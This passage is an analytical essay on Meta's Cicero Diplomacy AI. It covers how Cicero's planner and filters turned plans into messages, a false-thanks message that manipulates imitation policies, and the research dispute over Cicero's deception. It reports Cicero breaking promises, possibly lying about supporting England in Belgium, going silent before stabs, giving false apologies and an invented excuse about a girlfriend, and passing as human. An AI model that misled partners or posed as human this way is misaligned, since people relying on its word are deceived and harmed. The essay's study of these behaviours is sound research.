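The board is the same in all three cases, but the first two replies change the anchor, which changes the prediction of England's orders and therefore Cicero's best response. As an invented example, suppose that moving the armies away is worth 22% to France if England withdraws and 14% if England attacks, while keeping them on the coast is worth 19% and 17% in the same two cases. Moving away is then better whenever the chance of withdrawal is above one half. If that chance is 85%, moving away is worth 20.8% and staying is worth 18.7%, but if it is 10%, moving away is worth 14.8% and staying is worth 17.2%.

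This is a simple form of trust within a game, because France relies on what England has said and leaves itself exposed. The trust is also conditional, since Cicero attacks if the answer is hostile, even though it had just offered peace. *Human level full press Diplomacy some bare facts*, an online discussion of the research, cites the example in reply to a reader who had asked whether a player could persuade Cicero to adopt a different plan.

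The last reply reveals more about agreements because England says yes. A policy that only imitated people might follow the terms, because players who discuss an exchange like this often carry it out. Using search, Cicero rejected the part that would have left it exposed but still withdrew its fleet, which was a smaller concession.

Bakhtin and colleagues chose this position to illustrate the planner, and each case covers a single turn. If England withdrew as promised, Cicero would run a new search on the next turn, with the Channel now open. Whether the peace lasted would again depend mostly on the value function.

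### Thanks for an agreement that never existed

In another example, Cicero's planner rightly ignores a supposed agreement. England has an army ready to cross the sea, and the imitation policy assigns a probability of about 94% to England sending it to Norway. Russia, which would much prefer that the army go to Belgium, then writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this. After the message, the same policy assigns a probability of 85% to England sending the army to Belgium.

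Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the policy confuses cause and effect. In human games, people mostly send such thanks when they have an agreement, so the message is good evidence of what the other player is about to do. The policy learned this connection and applies it even when the message is false. Anyone who understood this could steer an agent that only imitates human play by thanking it for whatever they wanted it to do.

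Cicero's action rule limits the damage the false message can do. If Norway has the remaining 15% of the probability, the message gives Belgium an advantage of $0.003 \times \ln(0.85/0.15)$, or about half a percentage point of score. If Norway has only 1%, the advantage is about 1.3 points. Cicero would still choose Norway if England's expected score from it were higher by more than this advantage. Bakhtin and colleagues write that planning eliminates the weakness, and that seems nearly right for Cicero's own orders. But Cicero predicts other players' orders using λ values of up to 0.3, so a misleading message could still affect those predictions.

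The small λ that makes Cicero hard to fool also lets it break real agreements easily. The anchor uses an agreement as evidence of what a person would do next, and a convincing false message provides much the same evidence. At λ = 0.1, Cicero would almost never stab an ally against odds of 16 to 1, but Russia's false thanks would be worth at least 17 points, and England's army would go to Belgium. Making Cicero more faithful without making it more gullible would have required a separate check on what it had really agreed to.

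### The fixed end in 1908

The value function received the year as an input, so it could value the same position differently in different years. A player stabbed in the fall of 1903 has five years to retaliate, but Cicero's league games ended after the fall of 1908, so a player stabbed on that turn could not retaliate. The network could learn this difference if its training games ended at the same point as the league games.

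In the position described at the beginning, a successful stab on the last turn gains England 12.6 points, far more than the 0.83-point penalty at odds of 16 to 1. Cicero would therefore attack if it expected to succeed. Only the risk of failure could deter it, for instance if it predicted that Germany would guard its centers.

The effect on earlier turns is less clear. Backward induction assumes that players care only about their scores, but the copies in Cicero's training also followed human habits. With λ = 0.03 and human odds of 16 to 1 against a stab, a copy that stood to gain 12.6 points by stabbing on the last turn would still stay loyal about 19% of the time. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, a similar small doubt about a partner's type can keep cooperation going until near the end.

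The anchor may add to the effect. If most of the human games it was trained on continued past 1908, it would predict that people in 1908 still act as though they will keep dealing with each other. The design therefore suggests that Cicero's restraint would weaken over the last few turns instead of being absent from the start. This is an inference, and the little evidence from actual play is mixed.

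In *On the Diplomacy AI*, Mowshowitz lists the game's fixed end among Cicero's advantages. He writes that Cicero understood when the game would end and adjusted to it, while many people start planning for the end only late. In the video he discusses, the human player seems to suddenly remember the deadline in 1907. A reader disagreed in the comments, pointing out that in the last round of moves of the same game, the bot playing Turkey missed a chance to take Rumania and the one playing Germany missed London. These missed captures could also be tactical errors, so they don't show that either bot was sparing a partner.

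Nobody appears to have published a count of Cicero's stabs by game year. The closest measurement is in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), which compares messages with moves to identify deception in games between Cicero and people. This comparison can reveal broken promises, but it can miss a late stab if Cicero attacks a partner after saying nothing about its plans.

The data for such a count are public. According to *Diplomacy Cicero and Diplodocus*, the guide to a copy of the published code, the copy includes records of Cicero's games, with messages only from players who agreed to their release. A researcher could use the method of Niculae and colleagues to find pairs of players who had been supporting each other, then compare how often Cicero and the human players attacked such partners in 1908 and in earlier years. The human players faced the same deadline, so they would be a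 useful comparison. But the league provides at most 40 final turns, and in some of them Cicero will have had no partner within reach, so only a large increase in its attacks would be detectable.

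## What Cicero told its partners, and the dispute over deception

Meta's researchers described Cicero as largely honest, meaning that each message matched the plan it had when it wrote the message. It could still drop an agreement whenever a new calculation favoured a different move. Critics who read the game records replied that Cicero made promises it never intended to keep. Deciding which side is right requires knowing how the program turned plans into messages.

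### How messages followed plans

Cicero's messages came from a language model that Bakhtin and colleagues trained on nearly 13 million messages from human games. A model that only imitated these messages would sometimes lie, because the people who wrote them did. The researchers therefore gave the model an extra input called the intent, the planned moves of the sender and the recipient. For example, if the intent shows Cicero moving into Bulgaria with its partner's support, the model might write a request for that support.

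To learn this connection, the model needed training data that paired human messages with the plans behind them, but the game records contain only the orders that players finally submitted. Pairing messages with those orders would have taught it the wrong connection whenever a player broke a promise. If Germany promised to leave Denmark and then stayed, for example, the model would have learned that a player who plans to stay should promise to leave.

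The researchers instead trained a second model to predict orders from conversations, and used its predictions as the plans. Before training it, they removed turns in which a player had probably lied. They gave each turn a lie score:

$$L(s_t, D_t) = \max_{i,j}\sum_{m\in M} P_{i\to j}(m \mid s_{t+1}, D_t)$$

Here $D_t$ is the conversation on turn $t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the game at the start of the next turn, and $M$ is a set of complaints such as "you lied to me last turn". The sum is the predicted probability that player $i$ would send player $j$ one of these complaints, and the score comes from the pair of players with the highest sum. The researchers dropped the 5% of turns with the highest lie scores.

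The second model then labelled each message with the orders it seemed to describe. Its input included nothing written later in the turn, and the researchers inserted lines in which both players said they had entered their orders, so that the model would take each message at face value. On a small test set, its labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

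Germany's false promise now carries the label "leaves Denmark", so the language model learns to write such a promise when the plan is to leave. The 5% cut applied only to the labelling model. The language model still learned from liars' messages, but they were paired with the plans the liars had pretended to have.

During a game, the planner supplied the intent behind each message, which consisted of a move for Cicero and a move for the recipient. Cicero's move was the one it meant to play at that point. The planner produced only one such move at a time, so messages to different players started from the same plan unless the plan changed in between. To choose what to request of the recipient, Cicero considered moves that the recipient seemed reasonably likely to make and that a person might propose in that conversation, then picked the one that gave Cicero the highest expected score.

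Two experts checked unfiltered messages written for 126 positions. When the model saw Cicero's intent, 93% of its messages fitted Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a model that saw the board but not the intent.

Cicero's opening messages were friendly because the model imitated the style of sample messages written by Diplomacy experts. Bakhtin and colleagues had the experts write messages such as an offer from Austria to keep the German border free of armies. The program inserted two of these into the conversation history before Cicero wrote its first message of the game.

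### What an intent leaves out

A message can match the plan without disclosing all of it. One illustration in the *Science* article shows what Cicero, playing England, would write if it planned to send an army to Norway and also move against Russia in the Barents Sea. It tells Germany about both moves but asks Russia only whether it would mind an English army in Norway.

An intent also covers only the orders of two players. The researchers considered adding third parties' moves or the tone of a message, but richer intents would have been harder to label and choose. So if Cicero wrote about France's plans, why it had attacked last year, or where it had been for the past ten minutes, it had no plan to compare the message with. Promises about later years also had a weak basis, since the planner chose moves only for the current turn.

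### Promises that lasted seconds

Cicero exchanged an average of 292 messages per game, or about 18 in each of the sixteen turns. Each message triggered a new plan, so Cicero replanned roughly every 16 seconds during a five-minute negotiation.

In the earlier example, taking Denmark was worth 28% to England if there was a 70% chance that Germany had left it empty, and 30% if the chance was 90%. Suppose Cicero, playing England, starts with the 70% estimate, and supporting Germany is worth 28.5%, so it plans to support Germany and writes to say so.

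Cicero makes its promise sincerely. Germany trusts it, thanks Cicero, and promises to send its own unit out of Denmark to help, which raises Cicero's estimate to 90%. If the value of support stays the same, the stab now gains 1.5 points, more than the 0.83-point penalty in that example, so Cicero switches to the attack.

Cicero's design did not require it to tell Germany that the plan had changed. Cicero would base any further message on the new plan, but the message would also have to pass the filters, which made a warning less likely.

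### A filter against lies and a filter against candour

Each draft message went through a series of checks, including sixteen classifiers that screened for nonsense and together rejected 53% of drafts in tournament games. Two other filters matter more for honesty.

The filter for intent mismatch uses a model that predicts orders from conversation. The model estimates the probability of Cicero's intended move twice, once without the draft message and once as if Cicero had sent it. The filter rejects the draft if it lowers the probability by more than 0.005. For example, if Cicero plans to take Denmark, a promise to stay away makes the attack look less likely, so the filter should reject the promise. A question about Russia should barely change the estimate, so it should pass.

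Bakhtin and colleagues tuned this filter on 1,013 messages from an early version of Cicero, 20 of which contradicted its plan. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%) and also rejected 24% of the other messages. That leaves 7 contradictory messages among about 760, or just under 1%. Cicero sent an average of 128 messages a game, so at that rate about one message per game would have misstated its plan at the time it was sent. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and the other filters may have caught some of the remaining contradictory messages, but it suggests that lies about current plans were rare but still possible.

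The value filter was meant to stop Cicero from revealing too much. The researchers compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where a player who honestly announces rock will lose. For each of eight draft messages, the program predicts how the recipient would play after reading it and calculates Cicero's expected score from its intended move. The filter acts only if the expected scores for the best and worst drafts differ by at least 0.7 percentage points or by a factor of at least 1.1, limits that the researchers chose so that it would act about 15% of the time. It then drops the worst three drafts, and the program picks one of the remaining five at random. When Diplomacy experts in a test preferred one of two messages, they chose the one the filter had kept 62% of the time.

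The table shows how the two filters might treat four of the eight drafts when Cicero plans to take Denmark. The probabilities are invented.

| Draft message to Germany | Chance that Denmark is empty | Cicero's expected score | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announces the attack | 20% | 23.0% | Value filter drops it |
| Complains about Germany's fleet | 60% | 27.0% | Depends on the other drafts |
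| Asks about Russia's plans | 85% | 29.5% | Passes both filters |
| Promises to stay out of Denmark | 95% | 30.5% | Mismatch filter rejects it |

The false promise has the highest expected score, so the value filter would keep it, and only the mismatch filter could remove it. The honest warning has the lowest score. Friendly messages about something else pass the filters. The value filter scores only the current turn, so it doesn't account for how Germany will remember that conversation after losing Denmark.

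### Silence, then an apology

In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, Markus Zijlstra says that Cicero generally did not lie about its moves. But once it had decided to stab a player, or do something else the player would clearly dislike, it stopped writing to them. It also sometimes failed to answer an ally who had turned down its proposal and suggested one that was worse for Cicero.

According to Zijlstra, the language model wrote drafts that were honest about the plan, but the filter for strategic value rejected them all. This doesn't match the supplement to the *Science* article, in which the filter drops three of eight drafts and always leaves five.

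Together, the filters could have produced the silence. People seldom tell a victim that they are about to attack, so the language model had few examples of what to write when given a hostile plan. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that such plans sometimes took it outside its training data. Its drafts would then tend to be either falsely friendly, which would fail the mismatch filter, or strange, which would fail the nonsense classifiers. In live games the mismatch filter rejected 19% of drafts. If it worked independently of the nonsense classifiers, about 62% of ordinary drafts would fail at least one of these checks, and eight in a row would fail 2% of the time. If a hostile plan raised the failure rate to 90%, eight in a row would fail 43% of the time.

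Cicero may also have written no drafts in some of these cases. A separate model decided whether to contact each player, based on the board and the conversation but not on Cicero's plan. The researchers added a rule that Cicero should try to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two years. From the third year, the rule applied only to players Cicero initially planned to cooperate with, such as through a supported move or a joint attack. This would usually exclude a player Cicero was about to betray. Zijlstra may also have been thinking of an earlier version of the value filter, or have remembered several filters as one.

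Cicero probably did not calculate that its silence would help it, because the value filter described in the supplement compares draft messages with each other, not with sending nothing.

According to Zijlstra, Cicero would often begin the next turn by apologising, saying that it hadn't seen the other player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. It did this particularly when a player it was still working with disliked its move. These players often accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, while Cicero kept the better position it had gained. The excuse worked less well when Cicero used it several times on the same player.

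The excuse would normally have been false, since every incoming message triggered a new calculation. Zijlstra presumes that Cicero learned it from its training data, in which people often say this after a silence. The mismatch filter could not detect the falsehood because an intent does not record which messages Cicero has read. The value filter might have favoured the apology if the planner predicted that a player who received one would be less likely to attack.

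The language model, like the value function, could make Cicero look like a patient partner. It could repair some of the damage from an unwelcome move by using the words people use.

### What Meta claimed

In the *Science* article, Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The blog post *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of the developers, as saying that Cicero was designed "to never intentionally backstab". He said that all its messages matched its plans at the time, but that those plans sometimes changed.

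The team repeated this position on Reddit, where MetaAI_Official wrote that Cicero didn't always follow through on what it had discussed, but "does not intentionally lie". In the same answer, the team wrote that the best human players seldom lie, because lying destroys the trust they have built. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who worked on Cicero, said that it got clearly better results when it was honest and worked with allies over the long term.

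Lewis had said only that Cicero's messages matched its current plans, but publicity made the claim sound broader. Meta's web page about Cicero presents honesty as one of Cicero's tactics, and Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* reported that Cicero's creators had deliberately removed its ability to lie. A reader who heard that Cicero couldn't lie would hardly expect it to offer a player support and then attack that player a few minutes later.

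Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed Meta's account in *AI Deception*, a survey released as a preprint in 2023 and published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. A program can meet this definition without having beliefs or intentions. They also argue that to commit honestly, a player must mean the commitment when making it and then keep it. They conclude from the game records that Cicero failed both requirements.

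### The promise about Belgium

Their main example comes from a league game in which Cicero played France and finished with more than twice as many centers as the runner-up. In the published version, the turn goes as follows:

1. Cicero and Germany agree on an alliance against England, and decide to invade the North Sea.
2. Cicero tells England that it will cooperate, and that it will support England's move from the North Sea to Belgium.
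3. Once England believes this, Cicero reports back to Germany.
4. When the players reveal their orders, Cicero attacks England in Belgium instead of supporting it.

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero can't have simply changed its mind, because it planned with Germany to betray England before it made its deal with England.

Cicero's honesty towards Germany in their agreement is not in question, because Cicero proposed an attack on England and later carried one out. The message to England matters most, and it can be read in two ways.

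If Cicero already planned to attack Belgium when it wrote to England, the offer of support was a lie. The mismatch filter should usually reject such messages, but it missed about a third of them in testing, so it's quite possible that this one got through.

The offer may also have been sincere. An English fleet that moves to Belgium leaves the North Sea open to Germany, so real support for that move would have helped the plan against England. Cicero chose its requests by looking for the recipient's move that would benefit Cicero most, and this move fits that well. Cicero could then have switched from supporting England to attacking Belgium later in the turn, so the order of the conversations doesn't prove that the promise was false when Cicero made it.

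But the second reading is a weak defence, because Cicero's plan against England need not have changed between the two conversations. On that reading, Cicero would have been encouraging England to leave the North Sea without mentioning that it had just agreed with Germany to invade it. What Cicero said about its own orders would have been true, but England would still have been misled because Cicero said nothing about Germany's.

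Cicero wrote to Germany, "England thinks I'm supporting him". This looks like an admission and suggests that Cicero had by then given up any plan to help England, but it doesn't show when the plan changed. The language model received Cicero's conversations with all six other players, so it could describe what England had been told without having planned to mislead England. Even so, if Cicero no longer intended to support England, it told Germany so and left England believing the earlier promise.

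The attack on Belgium then broke the promise, whatever Cicero had planned when making it. The messages and final orders aren't enough to tell whether the promise was also a lie, because that depends on the intent the program used for the message to England.

In the 2023 preprint, Park and colleagues write instead that Cicero promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. That promise would have directly contradicted the plan with Germany, so it would be much harder to see as sincere. The published account describes an offer of support to Belgium, which leaves more doubt about whether Cicero's words were deceptive, though the result is equally clear in both versions.

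Meta made its statements about changes of mind in 2022, before the preprint, so they address the criticism in general but not this example. *We Need to Talk About Cicero*, a later essay, tests the same defence against the transcript. It accepts that Cicero's plan could technically have changed after each message, so that every message was honest when sent. It then rejects this as an absurd way to think about deception, arguing that what matters is whether Cicero's words and moves together misled and harmed another player.

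The essay compares two people who back out of sharing a flat. One has secretly signed for another place but keeps pretending to go along with the plan. The other agrees in good faith but is later offered a job in a different town. The second has honestly changed their mind, but a considerate person would tell the would-be flatmate straight away. Cicero had no rule requiring it to tell a partner when its plan changed. It recalculated its plan within seconds and could leave its partner relying on the old one until the orders appeared.

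### Broken pacts and invented reasons

Park and colleagues also give examples of simpler betrayals. In the same league game, Cicero agreed with England to keep units out of an area, but soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take "the guaranteed gains in Turkey" and then stab Austria.

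Both are broken agreements of the kind that Lewis had acknowledged. It is less clear whether Cicero's explanation to Russia was also false. The planner estimated how likely each neighbour was to attack, so the risk of a Russian stab may have influenced the decision. But the language model received no record of the calculation behind an earlier move. Bakhtin and colleagues write that intents gave them little control over explanations, and they trained classifiers to catch bad ones. Cicero gave an explanation that a person playing Austria might give, and if it was accurate, that was partly luck.

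Cicero's plainest falsehood was unrelated to the game itself. Meta's systems failed for ten minutes during a game, and when a player later asked Cicero where it had been, it said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The researchers had blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to stop the model from inventing details about its life or the website, but the filter didn't catch this answer. Park and colleagues suggest that the answer may have made the player trust Cicero more by making it seem human. That is plausible, but one answer isn't enough evidence that Cicero chose the excuse for this purpose. The players did not know that one of their opponents was a bot, so even a casual remark about a personal life could reinforce their belief that it was human.

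### Four kinds of dishonesty

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word, deception, for behaviour that the design treated in different ways.

| Behaviour | How the design treated it | Evidence from games |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about a current plan | Tried to exclude it, with an imperfect filter | The offer of support to Belgium may be a case |
| Breaking a promise | Allowed it whenever the plan changed | Clear cases against England and Russia |
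| Withholding a warning | Allowed it, and the value filter encouraged it | England heard nothing of the planned invasion; Zijlstra describes silence before stabs |
| Giving a false excuse | Had no general check, only a list of blocked phrases and classifiers for bad messages | The invented girlfriend; the apologies for unseen messages that Zijlstra reports |

Meta's narrow claim that Cicero's messages were designed to match its current plans describes the program well. But Park and colleagues are right that people normally expect much more of an honest partner. A player deciding whether to leave a border open wants to know what Cicero will do when the turn ends, and a message that matched Cicero's plan when it was sent gave no assurance about that.

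Neither side's evidence shows how often Cicero misled people. Park and colleagues chose striking examples from 40 league games with 5,277 messages from Cicero, and from public sources. These examples refute any claim that Cicero never deceived anyone, but not Meta's claim that it was largely honest. Meta based its claim mainly on how the researchers had built the dialogue system. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* later measured deception in games with people and found Cicero less deceptive than its human opponents.

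Another objection is that honest components can produce a dishonest system. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that training could have taught Cicero to favour statements that lead to advantageous betrayals later, even if each statement was honest when made. Cicero's training left little room for that, because its self-play games contained no conversations and its value function never received a message, so neither could teach it which statements would help it years later in the game. But Gwern's point holds within a single turn, because Cicero chose its requests by their expected benefit to itself, and the value filter removed the drafts that hurt its score most. A series of accurate messages could therefore leave a partner exposed to attack, although no part of the program had learned to deceive.

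Adam Lerer, another of the developers, said the team had abandoned deception partly because Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying". It couldn't estimate how much a particular lie would hurt its chances of cooperating with the same player later, and the honesty rule made that estimate unnecessary. Breaking a promise can damage trust just as much, but the developers added no similar rule against it and left that choice to the planner.

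## Cicero's games with people

Cicero did well against people even though it could drop an agreement at any moment. It is harder to tell how much of its success came from cooperation and how much from good moves, because a final score doesn't separate the two.

### The 2022 league

Cicero played its 40 games in a "blitz" league on webDiplomacy, where each negotiation lasts five minutes and a game takes under two hours. Bakhtin and colleagues report an average score of 25.8% for Cicero and 12.4% for its 82 opponents. Seven players share the score in each game, so the opponents' average is the remaining 74.2% divided by six. An equal split would have given each player 14.3%.

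Cicero came second among the 19 players with five or more games. The only player ahead of it averaged 35.1% over 11 games. In the full list of 83 players it came tenth, but six of the nine people above it had played only once. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league. The tournament had 21 participants and counted each player's best three games.

Diplodocus's average in its own tournament had a standard error of four points over 50 games. If Cicero's scores varied about as much, its standard error over 40 games would be about four and a half points. Cicero was therefore clearly better than average, but its rank could easily have been different. The player just below it, for example, averaged 24.5% over six games.

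The five-minute turns probably helped Cicero. Mowshowitz argues in *On the Diplomacy AI* that time pressure hardly affects a program but leaves a person very little time to think. Cicero also ran a separate machine for its conversation with each opponent, so it could negotiate with all six at once. Bakhtin and colleagues agree that longer negotiations would be a harder test, because people then make more detailed plans.

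### Trust without a reputation

Nobody told the players that one of their opponents was an AI, although webDiplomacy notifies its users that it takes part in AI research. The researchers said they withheld this because they wanted to know whether Cicero could pass as a person, and because they expected players to treat a known bot differently. In the earlier tournament without messages, some players had tried to identify the bot so they could attack it. After the study, the researchers told all the players about the AI and asked for consent to publish their conversations.

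No player sent a message during the games suggesting they had noticed that Cicero was a bot. One person wrote in a chat after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread.

The league hid usernames during play, so it tested whether Cicero could gain and use a partner's trust within a game. It hardly tested reputation across games, although many people played Cicero repeatedly. According to Bakhtin and colleagues' list of games per player, 45 of the 82 opponents played it at least twice. The 18 who played it five or more times filled 129 of the 240 opposing seats.

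Two people played Cicero 11 times each. Their average scores were 35.1% and 16.6%, both better than an average player's. They may have learned how to handle Cicero, or they may just have been good players who played often. The list gives only averages, so it doesn't show whether anyone improved from one game to the next.

Hiding players' identities favours an agent that breaks agreements, because new partners can't hold its past betrayals against it. The league score is therefore a poor guide to how Cicero would do in a group that remembered it from earlier games.

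### How often its support matched a partner's move

Bakhtin and colleagues also measured cooperation directly. They called a support order coordinated if the other player actually ordered the move it supported, and counted the coordinated support each player gave and received. They separately counted support orders of any kind that changed the result of a battle. All figures are averages per game.

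| Whose orders | Support orders for other players | Coordinated support moves | Supports that changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 6.9 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Cicero, before any talk that turn | 5.8 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Diplodocus-High | 7.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Human players | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The two middle rows show results for orders that nobody played. For each turn of the league games, the researchers worked out what Cicero would have ordered before anyone had sent a message, and what Diplodocus, which ignores messages, would have ordered. They then checked how well each set of orders fitted with what the other players did.

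Talking during the turn added about one coordinated move every two games. Diplodocus offered more support than Cicero, but less of it matched the other player's orders, so Cicero's conversations seem to have turned general offers of help into usable agreements. People still coordinated more than Cicero did, and the gap is probably wider than it looks, because Cicero's higher scores suggest that it usually had more units to give support with.

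The comparison has a bias in each direction. It could make talk look more useful than it was, because the other players had made their plans after talking to the real Cicero, and any other set of orders would tend to fit those plans less well. If Cicero had been silent, they might have planned around its likely moves instead. But every position in the comparison also came from a game in which Cicero had been talking for years, and the difference doesn't include the benefits of those earlier conversations.

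Counts of coordinated moves are also an imperfect measure of loyalty. They include support that Cicero gave just before turning on a partner, and they leave out turns when it helped a neighbour by not attacking.

### Simulated games, and the reward for talking a lot

Bakhtin and colleagues tested which parts of Cicero mattered by running simulated games with altered versions of it. Each version played 280 games against six copies of another agent. In most of the tests, these were imitation agents, which choose moves and messages by predicting what a strong human player would do.

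| The single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero, sending no messages but still reading them | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero, neither sending nor reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
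| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The 25.8% in this table matches Cicero's league score only by coincidence. It is what a weakened Cicero scored against bots.

Bakhtin and colleagues warn against treating the difference between 32.0% and 10.8% as a measure of how much talking helps. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages are usually on good terms. An imitation agent learns this association and behaves like an ally towards anyone who writes to it a lot. Scores against these agents rose almost in step with the number of messages sent. Cicero did slightly better, at 35.8%, with its nonsense filters switched off, because more messages got through.

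This is the same confusion of cause and effect that let Russia redirect an English army with false thanks. It makes imitation agents a poor substitute for people in testing how well an agent negotiates. The number of messages mattered much less against six Ciceros, where sending four times as many raised the score by only 1.4 points, about the margin of error.

The result for the value function is more informative because both versions of Cicero could talk. Without self-play training, Cicero scored about six points lower against either kind of opponent. Against other Ciceros, this drop was larger than the one from ignoring all conversation, though the difference was not much larger than the margins of error. The result fits the idea that much of Cicero's apparent patience came from the value function, but better tactics could also explain it.

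### Games in which people knew about the bots

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), by Wichayaporn Wongkamjan of the University of Maryland and colleagues, is the most detailed independent test of Cicero. The researchers ran 24 games, each with two to four people and with copies of Cicero playing the remaining powers. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. The researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each round of negotiation lasted ten minutes, and a game usually ended after 14 movement turns. The players knew that some of their opponents were bots, but not which ones.

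Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. With equal chances, it would win 20 or more only about 1% of the time. Comparing players of the same power gives a better measure, and Cicero averaged more centers than people did with each of the seven powers. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 centers against 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9). Some of these averages are based on few games, since people played England only five times.

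Cicero still won with longer turns, which is some evidence against the view that it depended on time pressure. But the setup gave it another advantage, because each game included three to five copies of Cicero, so each copy had several neighbours that played exactly as it did. The copies of DORA had a similar advantage when an outsider joined them.

The researchers wanted to compare what players said with what they did. Before each negotiation, people entered the moves they were planning, and the researchers took Cicero's initial plans from its logs. A program then extracted the moves mentioned in each message. If player $i$ names a move $a$ in a message to player $j$, the definitions are:

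$$\text{broken commitment: } a \notin A^{i}_{\text{final}} \qquad\quad \text{persuasion: } a \in A^{j}_{\text{final}} \ \text{ and } \ a \notin A^{j}_{\text{initial}}$$

$A_{\text{initial}}$ and $A_{\text{final}}$ are a player's orders before and after the talks. Player $i$ breaks a commitment if $i$ promises a move and does not make it. Player $i$ persuades $j$ if $i$ suggests a move that $j$ had not planned and $j$ then makes it. This definition of a broken commitment includes honest changes of plan that a player doesn't tell the partner about, so applying it does not require settling the dispute over what Cicero intended.

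| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Success rate of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 (0.8%) | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 (0.6%) | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 (1.2%) | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 (1.5%) | 21.1% |

The researchers conclude that people were more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. The finding about deception depends on whether it is measured per message or per seat. Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per seat in each game and people broke about 1.4, which is practically the same. Cicero looks more reliable per message because it sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, while people sent about 107.

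The detector also made many errors. Experts checked about 4,800 messages and found 28 broken commitments. The detector had caught 20 of these and raised 19 false alarms. It looked back only as far as the previous message, and it could not recognise a false promise of alliance that named no moves. It also missed deception by silence, and according to Markus Zijlstra, Cicero habitually went silent before a stab. The persuasion detector worked better, and 81% of the cases it flagged were real.

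People were about twice as successful at persuading each other as Cicero was at persuading them. Cicero's arguments may have been weak, or players may have discounted messages that seemed to come from a bot. People were even less successful at persuading Cicero, as expected, because its planner gives little weight to what a person would normally do after such a conversation.

### Lies, suspicion and grudges

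The players in these games also labelled their own lies as they sent them, and marked messages they received that they suspected were lies. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages and 7.1% of those from other people. Their suspicions of other people were usually wrong. Of the 162 messages they marked as lies, only five were among the 45 that the senders had labelled as lies. The higher rate of suspicion for Cicero is therefore weak evidence that it lied more. Players may have mistaken its errors and contradictions for dishonesty.

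People admitted telling 273 lies to Cicero and 45 to each other. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. As a share of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are about 5.3% and 2.0%, so people still lied to Cicero more than twice as often. The researchers think players lied to Cicero more because they believed it would not hold a grudge. However, people broke slightly fewer commitments per message with Cicero than with each other.

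If the researchers are right about the grudges, opponents' fear of revenge may have protected Cicero in the league, but Cicero did not have that protection in these games.

It is less clear than the researchers suggest whether people could tell which players were bots. They report an average F-score of 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 at the end. The F-score combines how many of the bots a player spotted with how often the player's guesses were right. But roughly two-thirds of each person's opponents were bots, so if the score is for spotting bots, someone who called every opponent a bot would get about 0.8.

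A survey with 42 responses suggests that people found Cicero a frustrating partner. Only 17% agreed that the AI players communicated transparently, compared with 45% for human players. Just over half disagreed that they could make plans with the AIs, while 31% said the same about human players. According to Meta's 2022 announcement, quoted in *Human level full press Diplomacy some bare facts*, players often preferred working with Cicero to working with other people. Both could be true, because the league's players did not know they were playing with a bot and the Maryland players did.

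### Alliances or tactics

The Maryland researchers believe that Cicero won mainly through tactics. They also ran 180 games among seven Ciceros, in which three could send messages and four could not. The three wrote normally in a third of the games, sent only messages about moves in another third, and sent random messages from old games in the rest. The kind of message made no significant difference. Messages about moves were worth 0.2 supply centers more than random ones (95% interval -0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia was worth 2.8 centers.

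This shows that the content of Cicero's messages mattered little to other Ciceros, but not that communication doesn't matter. In Meta's simulations, a Cicero that neither sent nor read messages scored 10.5% against six that did both, almost four percentage points below an equal share. The results are compatible because Meta's silent agent faced six opponents that could all coordinate against it, while most players in the Maryland games were silent. Neither result shows how people respond to what Cicero writes.

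In a follow-up study, *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024), Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues turned Cicero into an adviser for human players. They ran 12 games with 41 people, again with copies of Cicero playing the other seats. Each turn, the program randomly gave each person advice on moves, advice on messages, both or neither. Players gained slightly more centers when they received move advice, and gained the most when they received both kinds. They did slightly worse when they received only message advice.

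Novices accepted 33% of the advice on moves but only 6% of the suggested messages, so the study provides more evidence about the moves. It also measured gains turn by turn, so it would not capture a friendly message's benefit two game years later. Cicero won eight of the 12 games while playing about half the seats.

Gu and colleagues also noticed that when a player wanted an alliance with a neighbour, Cicero sometimes recommended moves that the neighbour would see as hostile. They suspect that this advice fit Cicero's goals better than the player's, and they write that it may be less useful to people willing to give up some individual advantage for a shared gain.

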